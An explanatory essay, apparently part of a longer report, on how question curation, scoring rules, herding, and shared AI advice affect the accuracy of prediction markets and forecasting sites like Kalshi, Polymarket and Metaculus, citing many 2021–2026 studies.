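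Between July 2024 and spring 2026, sport made up 80% of trading volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, while politics made up 4% and 32%, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Sport's share on Polymarket had reached 82% by July 2026, according to Exploding Topics' *Kalshi vs Polymarket* (2026), though the football World Cup ended that month and must explain part of the rise. The mix also depends on what a site offers. In October and November 2024, before Kalshi listed any sport, politics made up 90% of its volume.

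Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) argues that the vast majority of bets are on questions that would not produce useful information. Forecasts of football matches, for example, may be excellent without being useful. But traders who come for football mostly keep betting on football. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that, in a sample of nearly 12,000 accounts, the median trader made about three quarters of their trades on one topic.

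A curator could favor popular subjects before anyone has placed a bet. Mahrous trained a model that used only a market's listing and explained 75% of the variation in trading volume (on a logarithmic scale). The topic contributed more than the wording or the rules. Given one market that reached $1,000 in trading volume and one that didn't, a version of the model correctly identified which was which 94% of the time. When Mahrous trained it on markets up to late 2025 and tested it on later ones, the figure fell to 58%, barely better than chance. About 77% of the later markets used a form of question that wasn't in the training data.

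Markets with no close predecessor drew nearly four times as much money as others on the same topic in the same period. A curator that learned only from past clicks would therefore do worst on new kinds of questions, which are often the most popular.

### Who answers

If the people who choose a question differ from those who don't, their forecasts can share a bias, and a larger crowd won't remove it. Suppose people's private forecasts of a war are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, with a mean of 10%, and the more worried someone is, the more likely they are to answer. If the chance of answering is proportional to the forecast, the mean among those who answer is

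m + v/m,

where m is the mean of all the private forecasts and v is their variance. Here that gives 13.3%, a third too high if 10% was right. The bias grows with the variance, so it is worst where people disagree most.

Fans produce a similar error. If home fans and away fans each overrate their own team by 10 points, a crowd with equal numbers of both is unbiased. A crowd that is 70% home fans rates the home team 4 points too high, whether it has 100 members or 100,000.

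Crane and Strumpf (2026) generalize this in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. The error in a market's price is roughly proportional to the selection gap (how far traders differ from the voters they are forecasting) multiplied by how strongly traders' beliefs depend on their own type. Both factors weight traders by the money they commit, and if either is zero, selection causes no error.

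Crane and Strumpf tested this on Kalshi's election markets in the last month of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Critics had said that such markets favored Donald Trump because their users were mostly young men. About 86% of the traders were indeed men and half were under 30. But the money came mainly from areas that voted for Kamala Harris, and behavior differed greatly between casual and heavy traders:

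| Trades placed | Share of traders | Share of volume | Share of their presidential bets on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% |

Among traders with ten or fewer trades, those from areas 10 percentage points more Republican put about 5 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates. Among traders with more than 100 trades, Crane and Strumpf found no such link once they weighted trades by money. Home area is only a rough guide to a trader's politics, particularly for heavy traders in big cities, so some partisanship could have gone undetected.

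The single trades for Harris may not have been political either. Her contracts were cheaper, and casual bettors tend to overpay for longshots. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) documents this bias across more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts.

A market weights people by money, which protected Kalshi's price from its casual users. People with ten or fewer trades supplied 2% of Kalshi's volume, but they would have supplied 70% of the forecasts in a poll that counted the same people equally. Betting limits bring a market closer to such a poll. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, had a sharper partisan split in 2016, when registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%.

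Even a market without limits can't correct a price if none of its traders have the information. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. Even among markets run by the same people, those about outside events were better calibrated, so the difference doesn't come only from who runs them.

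Traders who had dealt with the person before were no better or worse at picking the winning side than strangers, so friends betting out of kindness do not seem to explain the overpricing. Some evidence suggests wishful thinking, since markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill, were not overpriced. Other traders also lacked information, as the person's own orders supplied 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events.

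Chen and colleagues found that a correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because prices poorly distinguished people who would succeed from those who would fail. A curator that fills a site with personal questions because people enjoy them can't fix the forecasts afterward with a formula. The traders could see the price, so social information may have caused some of the error.

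### The same skill, a different score

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores are not comparable between sets of questions with different base rates. Even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance and 0.25 on one with a 50% chance. If 80% of a site's questions are about 5% events and 20% are about 50% events, the perfect forecaster averages 0.088. If a curator reverses those proportions because close contests draw more bets, the average rises to 0.210.

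The score can even get worse while the crowd improves. Suppose a crowd's excess error, the amount by which its Brier score exceeds the perfect forecaster's, is 0.010 on every question. With the first mix, the site reports 0.098. The next year the crowd halves its excess error to 0.005, but 60% of the questions are now even contests. The site reports 0.174, which a journalist could mistake for a decline in skill.

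Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Kalshi contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. If 30% of a site's contracts at that price were political and 70% were about weather, 75% of them would pay out. The site would look perfectly calibrated at that price, although the price was 14 points too low for politics and 6 points too high for weather. If the mix changed to 70% politics and 30% weather, 83% would pay out, and the site would look badly calibrated even though its calibration within each subject had not changed.

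A site can correct for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses an adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = raw score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

If the average difficulty is 0.12, a raw score of 0.20 on a question of difficulty 0.18 becomes 0.14. This correction depends on accurate estimates of difficulty. If a site estimates difficulty from how well people did on a question, it needs forecasters who answer both hard and easy ones. A curator that sends football questions to football fans and interest rate questions to economists removes that overlap, so poor scores could mean either that a question was hard or that its forecasters were weak.

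### Does more betting mean better forecasts?

Much better forecasts on popular questions than on unpopular ones would be a reason to worry about where a curator sends people. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which handled far more money.

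The mix of questions explains much of this. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket disappeared once Clinton and Huang accounted for market type, though PredictIt remained more accurate than both. After that adjustment, busier markets were no more accurate than quiet ones. Their measure of accuracy is coarse because it treats a price of 51% the same as one of 99%.

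Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi with FiveThirtyEight, whose forecasts came from a statistical model based largely on polls. Since both forecast the same events, the mix of questions can't favor either:

| Kalshi's 2024 election contracts | Money traded | Kalshi's Brier score | FiveThirtyEight's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Presidential race in 56 states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
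| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $0.4 million | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $0.2 million | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's advantage shrinks in markets with less money and reverses in those with the least, as one would expect if thin markets attract too few skilled traders. But the table is much weaker evidence than it seems. The national race is a single event, so the forecaster who gave Trump the highest chance was bound to get the best score. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so the state results are far from independent. Kalshi opened the House district contracts only six days before the election, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge they can't distinguish the effect of thin trading from a bad week.

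Other evidence also contradicts a simple link between money and accuracy. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds larger errors in markets with small gaps between buying and selling prices, which are usually the busiest. It suggests that big elections attract traders who bet on sentiment, and that small markets differ in kind from large ones. A simpler possible explanation is that close contests attract the most bets and have high Brier scores even when the forecast probabilities are correct.

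*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that large trades in Kalshi's political markets were made at prices too close to 50%, more so than small trades. The pattern did not appear reliably on Polymarket. The Kalshi pattern is compatible with Crane and Strumpf's result, because heavy traders can be neutral between the parties and still too cautious.

None of these studies assigned attention at random, so they can't show what would happen if a curator moved 500 people from a busy market to a quiet one. They give reason to doubt that extra traders help an already busy market, but they provide much less evidence about markets with almost no traders, where the variance formula predicts the largest gains.

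### Questions written by AI

A site could cover neglected subjects cheaply if AI wrote the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the company FutureSearch to produce test questions for AI forecasters.

The system starts from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles plus some forecasts of company revenue. An AI agent with web access proposes up to seven rough questions from each text, and another agent adds precise rules for resolving them. Other agents then check whether each question is interesting to forecast, unambiguous, and resolvable by an AI. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 candidates remained. Several months later, three copies of a resolving agent looked up each outcome, and a different model broke ties.

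An expert who checked 100 resolutions found four errors. In two, the system gave the wrong answer, and in the other two it answered a question it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves about 95% of questions correctly and that about 4% of its questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. With a sample of 100, the true share needing annulment could be anywhere from 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus's human writers. Outside forecasters rated a separate sample and judged about 8% of the questions to be flawed and a further 17% to be trivial or uninteresting.

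The questions that survived were still somewhat difficult. About 29% of the events happened, so always forecasting 29% would have scored about 0.21. The best AI model that Bosse and colleagues tested scored 0.134.

This system does not rank questions by how many people will want to answer them. Regulation and policy made up 22.5% of the set, court cases 10%, and sport at most a few percent, reflecting the texts that the researchers supplied. The app that Meta planned would have started from trending topics, so the same kind of system would have produced a very different list. The technology makes it easy to write questions on neglected subjects, but also to write a thousand more about a popular sports match.

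Questions that people enjoy can also be hard to resolve. In Mahrous's data, markets on what Trump and other political or media figures would say drew plenty of money, but traders formally disputed 1% of them, about three times the overall rate. Disputes were rarest in markets settled by an automatic price feed.

### The case for following interest

Choosing questions for interest may attract more people, and some of those drawn by the popular questions may also forecast on the rest. In the ten-question example, though, if the split stayed as lopsided, the crowd would have to grow about ninefold for the average variance to fall to that of 1,000 forecasts split evenly.

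Growth on that scale does happen. Kalshi traded $98.2 billion in October 2026, according to Exploding Topics. At its long-run share of 4%, politics would account for $3.9 billion of that. Traders spent $338 million on Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 election. The $3.9 billion counts every contract at its full $1 value, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a subject can lose most of its share of a site and still have more money behind its prices than before.

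Casual bettors' losses also reward skilled traders for making market prices accurate. In Crane and Strumpf's data, people who made a single trade lost 56% of the money they traded, while the heaviest traders gained 1.5%. A skilled trader has little reason to study a market in which nobody makes mistakes. Polls have no comparable mechanism, since a careless forecast enters the average without earning anyone money.

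Another benefit is that people update their forecasts more often, because they return to subjects they like. The median sports trader in Pew Research Center's sample made 69 trades in six weeks, compared with 13 for the median politics trader. If the right probability for an event moves randomly by 2 points a day, a forecast that was right 25 days ago adds 25 × 0.02² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score. That is more than three times the loss from the crowds of ten in the example with correlated errors. On fast-moving questions, ten people who check the news every morning may forecast better than a hundred who answered once last month.

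Questions chosen for interest also need not be popular. A curator that matches each person to their own subject could find the 30 people who care about fisheries policy, and an AI could write questions for them at almost no cost. Bosse and colleagues' expert took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question by hand. At that rate, 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, which few sites would spend on groups that small.

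Some advocates of forecasting propose that a social network detect the subject of a user's post and offer a related question beside it, much as ForbesPredict does beside news articles. If a user complained about a government's handling of an epidemic, the network might ask them to forecast the number of deaths. The network would then show accurate forecasters' posts to more people. To limit copying, it would keep individual forecasts secret until the question resolved.

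This could reach millions of people who will never visit a forecasting site, and unlike ordinary engagement ranking, it would rank partly by accuracy. But people would see questions about a subject just when they were worked up about it, so alarmed users would answer more often than calm ones. The network could reduce this bias by also asking a random sample of users each question and comparing the two averages.

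### When the rewards point elsewhere

Scores and prizes also influence which questions people answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters can improve their own standing in ways that don't help the site.

Forecasters can improve their average scores by avoiding hard questions. Suppose a site ranks people by average Brier score and a forecaster's average is 0.09, or 0.1 × 0.9. Any event with a probability between 10% and 90% has an expected score above 0.09, even for someone who knows the exact probability, so answering such questions would tend to worsen the forecaster's average. The best forecasters then avoid uncertain questions, where their knowledge is most useful. A curator trained on clicks would show them fewer of these questions, because in click data avoidance looks like a lack of interest. The site's published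 score would improve because more of its forecasts would be about near-certain events.

If a site instead adds up how much each person beats the other forecasters' average score, the incentive reverses, and people should answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who knows nothing about a question still gains by entering the crowd's mean. By the diversity prediction theorem, the gain is exactly the variance of the forecasts, so someone who copies the mean gains the most on the questions where people disagree most, without adding information to any of them.

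One forecaster, then in Metaculus's top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median on every question. Copied forecasts also make the average slower to react to news, because people who copy on hundreds of questions rarely update them.

Metaculus's Peer Score, a newer measure, compares the logarithm of a person's forecast with the average logarithm of everyone else's. Copying the mean still earns points. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90%, copying their mean of 70% earns about 3 points if the event happens. It earns about 20 if the event doesn't happen, because the 90% forecast then gets a very low logarithmic score.

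Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts, because a good explanation helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen counted how often Metaculus's ten leading forecasters commented on the questions they answered. One commented on 60% of them, but five commented on 6% or fewer. In a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the organizers resorted to requiring at least three comments from each participant.

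## Archives of past forecasts: herding and shared AI advice

Sempere and Lawsen showed that a forecasting site can reward people for copying the crowd's median, but not how many people do it. Researchers have looked for herding in the past forecasts kept by forecasting sites and by central banks that survey economists. Da and Huang hid the crowd's forecast from randomly chosen people on Estimize, which researchers can't do with archived forecasts.

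### Why moving together proves little

Forecasts bunch together when people copy one another or read the same news. If a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, 40 economists may all cut their growth forecasts that week. The record would look much the same if one of them had done the analysis and the other 39 had copied it.

Checking whether people who differ from the crowd later move toward it can show herding where there is none. Suppose nobody sees anyone else's forecast, and each person's monthly forecast is the right answer plus a fresh random error. Someone who is 3 points above the average in May is there because of that month's error, so on average she will be back at the crowd's average in June. The test would wrongly show complete conformity. Clements, an econometrician, warns that apparent herding can come from such noise or from people taking in news slowly. His own tests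 on US survey forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 do not support herding.

A better test compares forecasts with outcomes. If people honestly report the middle of what they believe, the outcome should land above their forecast half the time, regardless of what the crowd predicts. If an economist expects 5% inflation but reports 4% because everyone else says 3%, the outcome will usually be above her forecast. Herding therefore makes forecasts above the crowd's average too low and those below it too high. The opposite pattern, called anti-herding, suggests that people exaggerate how much they disagree with the crowd. On a forecasting poll, if events happened 80% of the time when users said 70% and the crowd said 50%, users were shifting their forecasts toward the crowd's.

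Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied both tests to professional forecasts of nine exchange rates, some going back to the mid-1990s. The first test found herding in nearly nine out of ten cases when they compared each forecast with the average from the same date. It found herding in fewer than half when they used an older average, which forecasters could actually have seen. The outcome test found almost none. For forecasts one month ahead, 34% of forecasters showed anti-herding and 1% showed herding, on average across the currencies, and for three months ahead the figures were 54% and 1%. (The paper's text gives 18% for herding over all horizons, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

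The outcome test detects herding only when forecasters report something other than what they believe. A forecaster who reads the crowd's average and honestly changes her mind passes the test, even though her error is now correlated with everyone else's. An archive could therefore pass the test and still contain few independent forecasts.

### Estimating herding from stated uncertainty

Satopää, Jia and Keppo (2021), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, built a model to estimate how much experts care about agreeing. Each expert has one piece of evidence that everybody sees and one that nobody else sees, and tries to minimize

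(1 − h) × own error + h × distance from the others' forecasts,

where h is the level of herding. If a is the precision of the private evidence (1 divided by its variance) and b is the precision of the shared evidence, the expert gives the private evidence a weight of

(1 − h)a / [(1 − h)a + b].

When an expert's private evidence is as precise as the evidence everyone shares, an honest forecast gives each 50% of the weight. The published version of *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* estimates that experts put about 19% of their effort into making similar forecasts, which would lower the weight on private evidence to 45%.

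Herding adds much less to a large crowd's error than the shared evidence does. If the error in the shared evidence, which averaging can't remove, has variance 1, the crowd's squared error is 0.25 when everyone is honest and 0.31 when h is 0.19.

h can't be estimated from the average and spread of the forecasts alone, because a crowd with h = 0.19 produces exactly the same forecasts as an honest crowd whose shared evidence is 23% more precise. Satopää and colleagues avoid this problem by using surveys in which experts also state how uncertain they are. In the model, honest experts all state the same uncertainty, while herding experts state more uncertainty the further their private evidence is from the shared evidence.

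They applied the method to the European Central Bank's surveys of inflation, growth and unemployment forecasts from 1999 to 2019. The estimated level of herding rose until 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again. The herding model fit the data somewhat better overall than a model without herding, but it predicted left-out forecasts better in only 45% of 471 forecasting tasks. In US survey data, it did so in 57% of 232 tasks. The model also assumes that everyone's private evidence is equally good. But an expert with an unusual forecast may state more uncertainty because she knows less, and the method would count that as herding.

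A forecast for a yes-or-no question is a single number with no separate measure of uncertainty, so this method suits numeric questions better. Forecasting sites also collect repeated forecasts over months. Keppo and Satopää (2024) address this situation in *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* with a model in which people receive partly overlapping information over time.

### Crowd size and copying on Metaculus

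Metaculus's records show how a crowd's accuracy changes as it grows. The scores below come from 163 yes-or-no questions that had attracted 32 to 90 forecasters a quarter of the way through their lifetimes, excluding questions where the crowd's forecast was already below 10% or above 90%. The movement figures come from the same archive but may cover a slightly different set of questions.

| Forecasters so far | Brier score of the median | Average movement of the median since the previous row |
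|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 | – |
| 4 | 0.232 | 11.6 points |
| 8 | 0.197 | 9.4 points |
| 16 | 0.193 | 7.2 points |
| 32 | 0.179 | 7.4 points |

Most of the improvement came before the tenth forecaster, and accuracy on a separate set of 30 questions with more than 90 forecasters improved only slowly after that. Averaging probably explains only a small part of the improvement. The middle half of the forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points, which implies a variance of about 0.024 if they follow a bell curve. Going from 2 forecasters to 32 should then lower the Brier score by 0.024 × (1/2 − 1/32) = 0.011, but it fell by 0.057. The rest of the drop may be due to chance or to news that came out while the crowd was growing.

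Comparing different questions is even less informative. Across 626 questions, each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Many popular questions are also nearly certain, and leaving out the nearly certain ones removes almost all of the popular questions' advantage in accuracy. Questions with few forecasters may have accurate forecasts because the site's most active and skilled users answer them. If so, a curator that sent 30 casual visitors to a neglected question would not get the accuracy found in the archive for questions with 30 forecasters.

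If later users mostly copied the median, the spread of forecasts would narrow as the crowd grew and the median would settle. The middle half of forecasts was 19 points wide with 2 forecasters, 22 points with 4, and about 21 points with 8, 16 and 32, and the median kept moving. This is reasonable evidence that copying doesn't increase as a crowd grows, but not that it is rare. If 30% of users had entered the exact median at every stage, the width of the middle half would still stay the same from 8 forecasters to 32, although it would be only about half what it would be without copying.

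The numbers people enter are more direct evidence of herding. Metaculus users strongly prefer multiples of 5%, but even when the median is not a multiple of 5%, an unusual number of forecasts match it exactly. Some users therefore copy the median, though probably not enough to collapse the spread of forecasts.

### AI models as a shared source

People's errors can also become correlated if they all ask the same AI model, even if they never see each other's forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested whether switching between models would avoid this. He gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three companies, and asked each model for one probability per question. The models got the question and its background text but could not search for news.

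The three models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18, worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.084, even though the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

By the formula for effective crowd size, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 do as well as 1.2 independent ones. That figure is too low because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so when an unlikely event happens, even independent forecasters are all wrong in the same direction. If we treat the crowd's forecast as the right probability, models with completely independent mistakes would still have shown a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation between the models' own mistakes is then also about 0.5,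 so three models would do as well as 1.5 independent ones. This estimate is rough, but Spiro's main point still holds, since asking a second or third model added little.

### Looking for AI's influence on people

Spiro then tested whether the models had already influenced the human crowd. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each one, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 1, 2022 with its first after February 1, 2023.

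The crowd moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20 between its movement and the direction of the models. But both could have been moving toward the truth as news came in. When Spiro controlled for the eventual outcome, the crowd moved an extra 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts. The plausible range is −3% to 7%, so the result is not statistically significant. The test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and Spiro estimates that it would need about 500 questions to do so reliably.

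The result is still less informative about the present because of its timing. The second forecast came a few months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people used it for forecasting. Spiro also measured the pull of models he ran in 2025, which people could not have consulted at the time of that forecast. And Metaculus publishes a median, which barely moves if a small minority of users copy an AI.

In a third comparison, Spiro looked at which subjects people and models got wrong. Before ChatGPT launched, the Metaculus crowd overestimated technology questions by 25 points, and so did the models. Across five subjects, their biases correlated at 0.87. After the launch the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subjects and 60 later questions, the change may well be due to chance. Spiro attributes the earlier match to the models learning human biases from what people write. If that is right,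 an AI's advice may repeat a crowd's shared error instead of correcting it.

### AI forecasters in 2026

The models in Spiro's study are old, and AI forecasters have since nearly caught up with the best people. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by summer 2026, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasting agents, noted in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such agents held five of the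 top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

A forecaster in 2026 therefore has a much better reason to follow an AI's advice than one in 2023. But adding more AI forecasters doesn't help the way adding independent people does. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the best single bot scored 4.5 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals because it included many weak bots whose mistakes did not cancel out.

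### What a different model adds

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, studied how to choose a small team of models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament to test four leading models and one they had trained specially for forecasting. They then tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models.

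The best team took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 and choosing the best remaining team lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the rest.

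Adding a less accurate forecaster can improve an average more than adding a better one if its errors are less correlated with the other forecaster's. Suppose two models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average has an error variance of 0.90. Replacing the second model with one that has an error variance of 1.2, but a correlation of only 0.3 with the first, lowers the average's error variance to 0.71.

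The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no margins of error. Still, their results show that newer models remain similar to one another. In another test, six leading AI systems predicted the matches of a football tournament and agreed with each other far more often than they were right. They usually backed the bookmaker's favorite, so a majority vote among them added nothing.

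### AI agents that see each other's choices

AI forecasters can also copy one another if they see a running count of earlier choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the music experiment of Salganik and colleagues with AI agents instead of teenagers. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Groups of agents from each of 13 models saw either no counts, the counts of earlier recommendations, or songs sorted by those counts, as in the original.

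Seeing the counts moved the agents' choices away from their independent ones about nine times as far as it had moved people's when songs were in random order, and four times as far when songs were sorted by popularity. People's choices had drifted back toward the songs' independent popularity in 15 of the 16 groups. The AI groups showed no consistent drift back, at least within their 720 agents.

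More capable models herded less. When songs were sorted by popularity, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far, so the newest models may do better still. The comparison with people is rough because people heard the songs while the agents read lyrics. Unlike forecasters, the agents also weren't rewarded for accuracy. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, which probably made copying worse than it would be in a mixed crowd.

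A site might use AI forecasters to add forecasts to questions that have few. If the AIs can see the crowd's forecast, some may submit it with small changes, and many more forecasters will appear to support the aggregate. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournament to prevent this.

### A crowd that never sees its own average

A curator that writes a summary or a forecast for every question can correlate users' errors even if it never shows them the crowd's average. The size of the effect depends mainly on how far people move toward what the curator tells them. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured how far people moved toward AI advice, using 69 participants in an online game about running a city. Participants made a forecast, saw recommendations from two AI sources and then made a final forecast. On average, they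 gave their first forecast only about a third of the weight in their final one. Experienced forecasters answering questions they know well would probably give their own forecasts more weight.

Suppose 1,000 people are each typically off by 20 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.05 with each other. The curator shows everyone an AI forecast that is typically off by 10 points, with an error independent of theirs.

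| Movement toward the AI forecast | Typical individual error | Correlation between errors | Typical error of the crowd's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 points | 0.05 | 4.5 points |
| 17% | 16.7 points | 0.06 | 4.1 points |
| One third | 13.7 points | 0.11 | 4.5 points |
| Two thirds | 9.4 points | 0.53 | 6.8 points |

If people move two thirds of the way toward the shared advice, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's game, each person's error falls by more than half, but the crowd's error rises by half. By the formula for effective size, the thousand people are then equivalent to about two independent forecasters instead of 20, although each of the two is much more accurate than before. The displayed average on Estimize involved the same trade-off between individual and crowd accuracy.

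The same AI can help the crowd if people have to look for its advice. In the game, some participants didn't seek AI advice when it took an extra step. If 30% of users ask the AI and move two thirds of the way toward its forecast, the crowd as a whole moves 20% of the way, and its typical error falls to 4.1 points. If a curator puts the same forecast at the top of every page, users no longer need the extra step, and the error rises toward 6.8 points.

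These figures depend on how accurate the AI is. If forecasters move two thirds of the way toward the AI's forecast, the crowd's average improves whenever the AI is typically off by less than 6.4 points. An AI as accurate as the crowd's original average, off by 4.5 points, would reduce the crowd's error to 3.4. The best systems of 2026 may be that accurate on many questions. If so, relying heavily on them would improve the average forecast even though it makes errors more correlated. The improvement is smaller if the AI shares the crowd's biases, as Spiro's comparison of subjects suggests older models did.

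An AI may also show users the crowd's forecast indirectly. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, which shows them the current market price for some questions, and found that 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A site can hide its average from users until they have forecast, but if its AI has read a rival market's price, users still see much the same number. The site then wrongly treats their forecasts as independent of the crowd's.

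A summary without a forecast has a weaker effect, which depends on whether people stop reading for themselves. In the model by Satopää and colleagues, without any herding, a large crowd's squared error is

b / (a + b)²,

where a is again the precision of each person's private evidence and b that of the shared evidence. If both are 1, the error is 0.25. A summary that doubles the shared evidence lowers it to 0.22 if people keep up their own research. If the summary leads them to do half as much, so that a falls to 0.5, the error rises to 0.32, although each person's own squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Each user would reasonably conclude that the summary had helped.

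## Curation and aggregation designed for accuracy

A site can limit this damage by finding out what people think before showing them anything. Its curator can then choose displays that improve people's forecasts, and the site can correct its aggregate forecast for the evidence people still have in common. These steps don't help with questions that too few people see.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

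Estimize has users enter a forecast before they see anyone else's. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast from everyone for a while after a question opens, which it says keeps the first forecasts from influencing later ones too much. Users then see the crowd's forecast unless they turn it off in their settings. Under an older rule, Metaculus hid it until 10 people had answered.

The value of such a rule depends on how strongly people follow the displayed average. In the earlier example, 100 people forecast in turn, and each moves a fraction w of the way toward the running average. The table gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as the final average if the site hid the running average from the first few people.

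| Pull of the display, w | Average shown from the start | Hidden from the first 10 people | Hidden from the first 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82 | 88 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 63 | 77 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 24 | 47 |

Hiding the first 10 forecasts makes a big difference if people mostly copy others, but little if they mostly trust their own judgment. Dasaratha and He apply the same idea in their proposal to show random items first and popular ones later. The benefit of hiding forecasts probably fades on questions that stay open for months, because the early private forecasts go out of date.

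If everyone forecasts privately first, as on Estimize, the site can average those private forecasts and keep the full value of 100 independent forecasts, however strongly users are pulled toward the crowd's number. Users lose no accuracy, since they can revise as soon as they see the other forecasts. The main drawback is careless entries from people who only want to see the crowd's number. If one person in five types 50% to unlock it and the rest average 10%, the mean rises to 18%, while the median would move much less.

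A company paid by engagement has some reason to adopt this rule, because it leads people who are curious about the crowd to enter a forecast. Estimize users did enter more forecasts when they couldn't see other users' forecasts. The company has less reason to adopt a fixed hidden period, because new questions would look empty just when people are most curious about them, and a site like ForbesPredict would have no hints to sell.

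Temporarily hiding the crowd's forecast also makes copying it less effective. According to Metaculus, a bot that enters 50% during the hidden period will score poorly, and skilled forecasters can build a lead in that time. *Metaculus launches Quarterly Cup Tournament* explains that the site used longer hidden periods in this tournament on current events to help identify the best forecasters. But someone who always copies the crowd still does well on one of the site's leaderboards, as Metaculus staff acknowledged in a discussion under *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*. They suggested a leaderboard that counts only the last forecast before the crowd's number appears, which is how the "spot" scores in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* work.

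Scoring people against the crowd's forecast would remove the reward for copying it. But Metaculus found that the crowd is so hard to beat that most forecasters had negative scores, which demoralized many of them.

One step Metaculus takes to improve accuracy would also suit a company paid by engagement. The site emails users a reminder, then withdraws a forecast if the user doesn't change or confirm it within 10% of the question's lifetime. To keep a forecast active on a question that stays open for a year, a user has to come back about every five weeks. When people ignore the reminders, fewer forecasts remain, but those that do are more recent.

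### A panel that never sees the crowd

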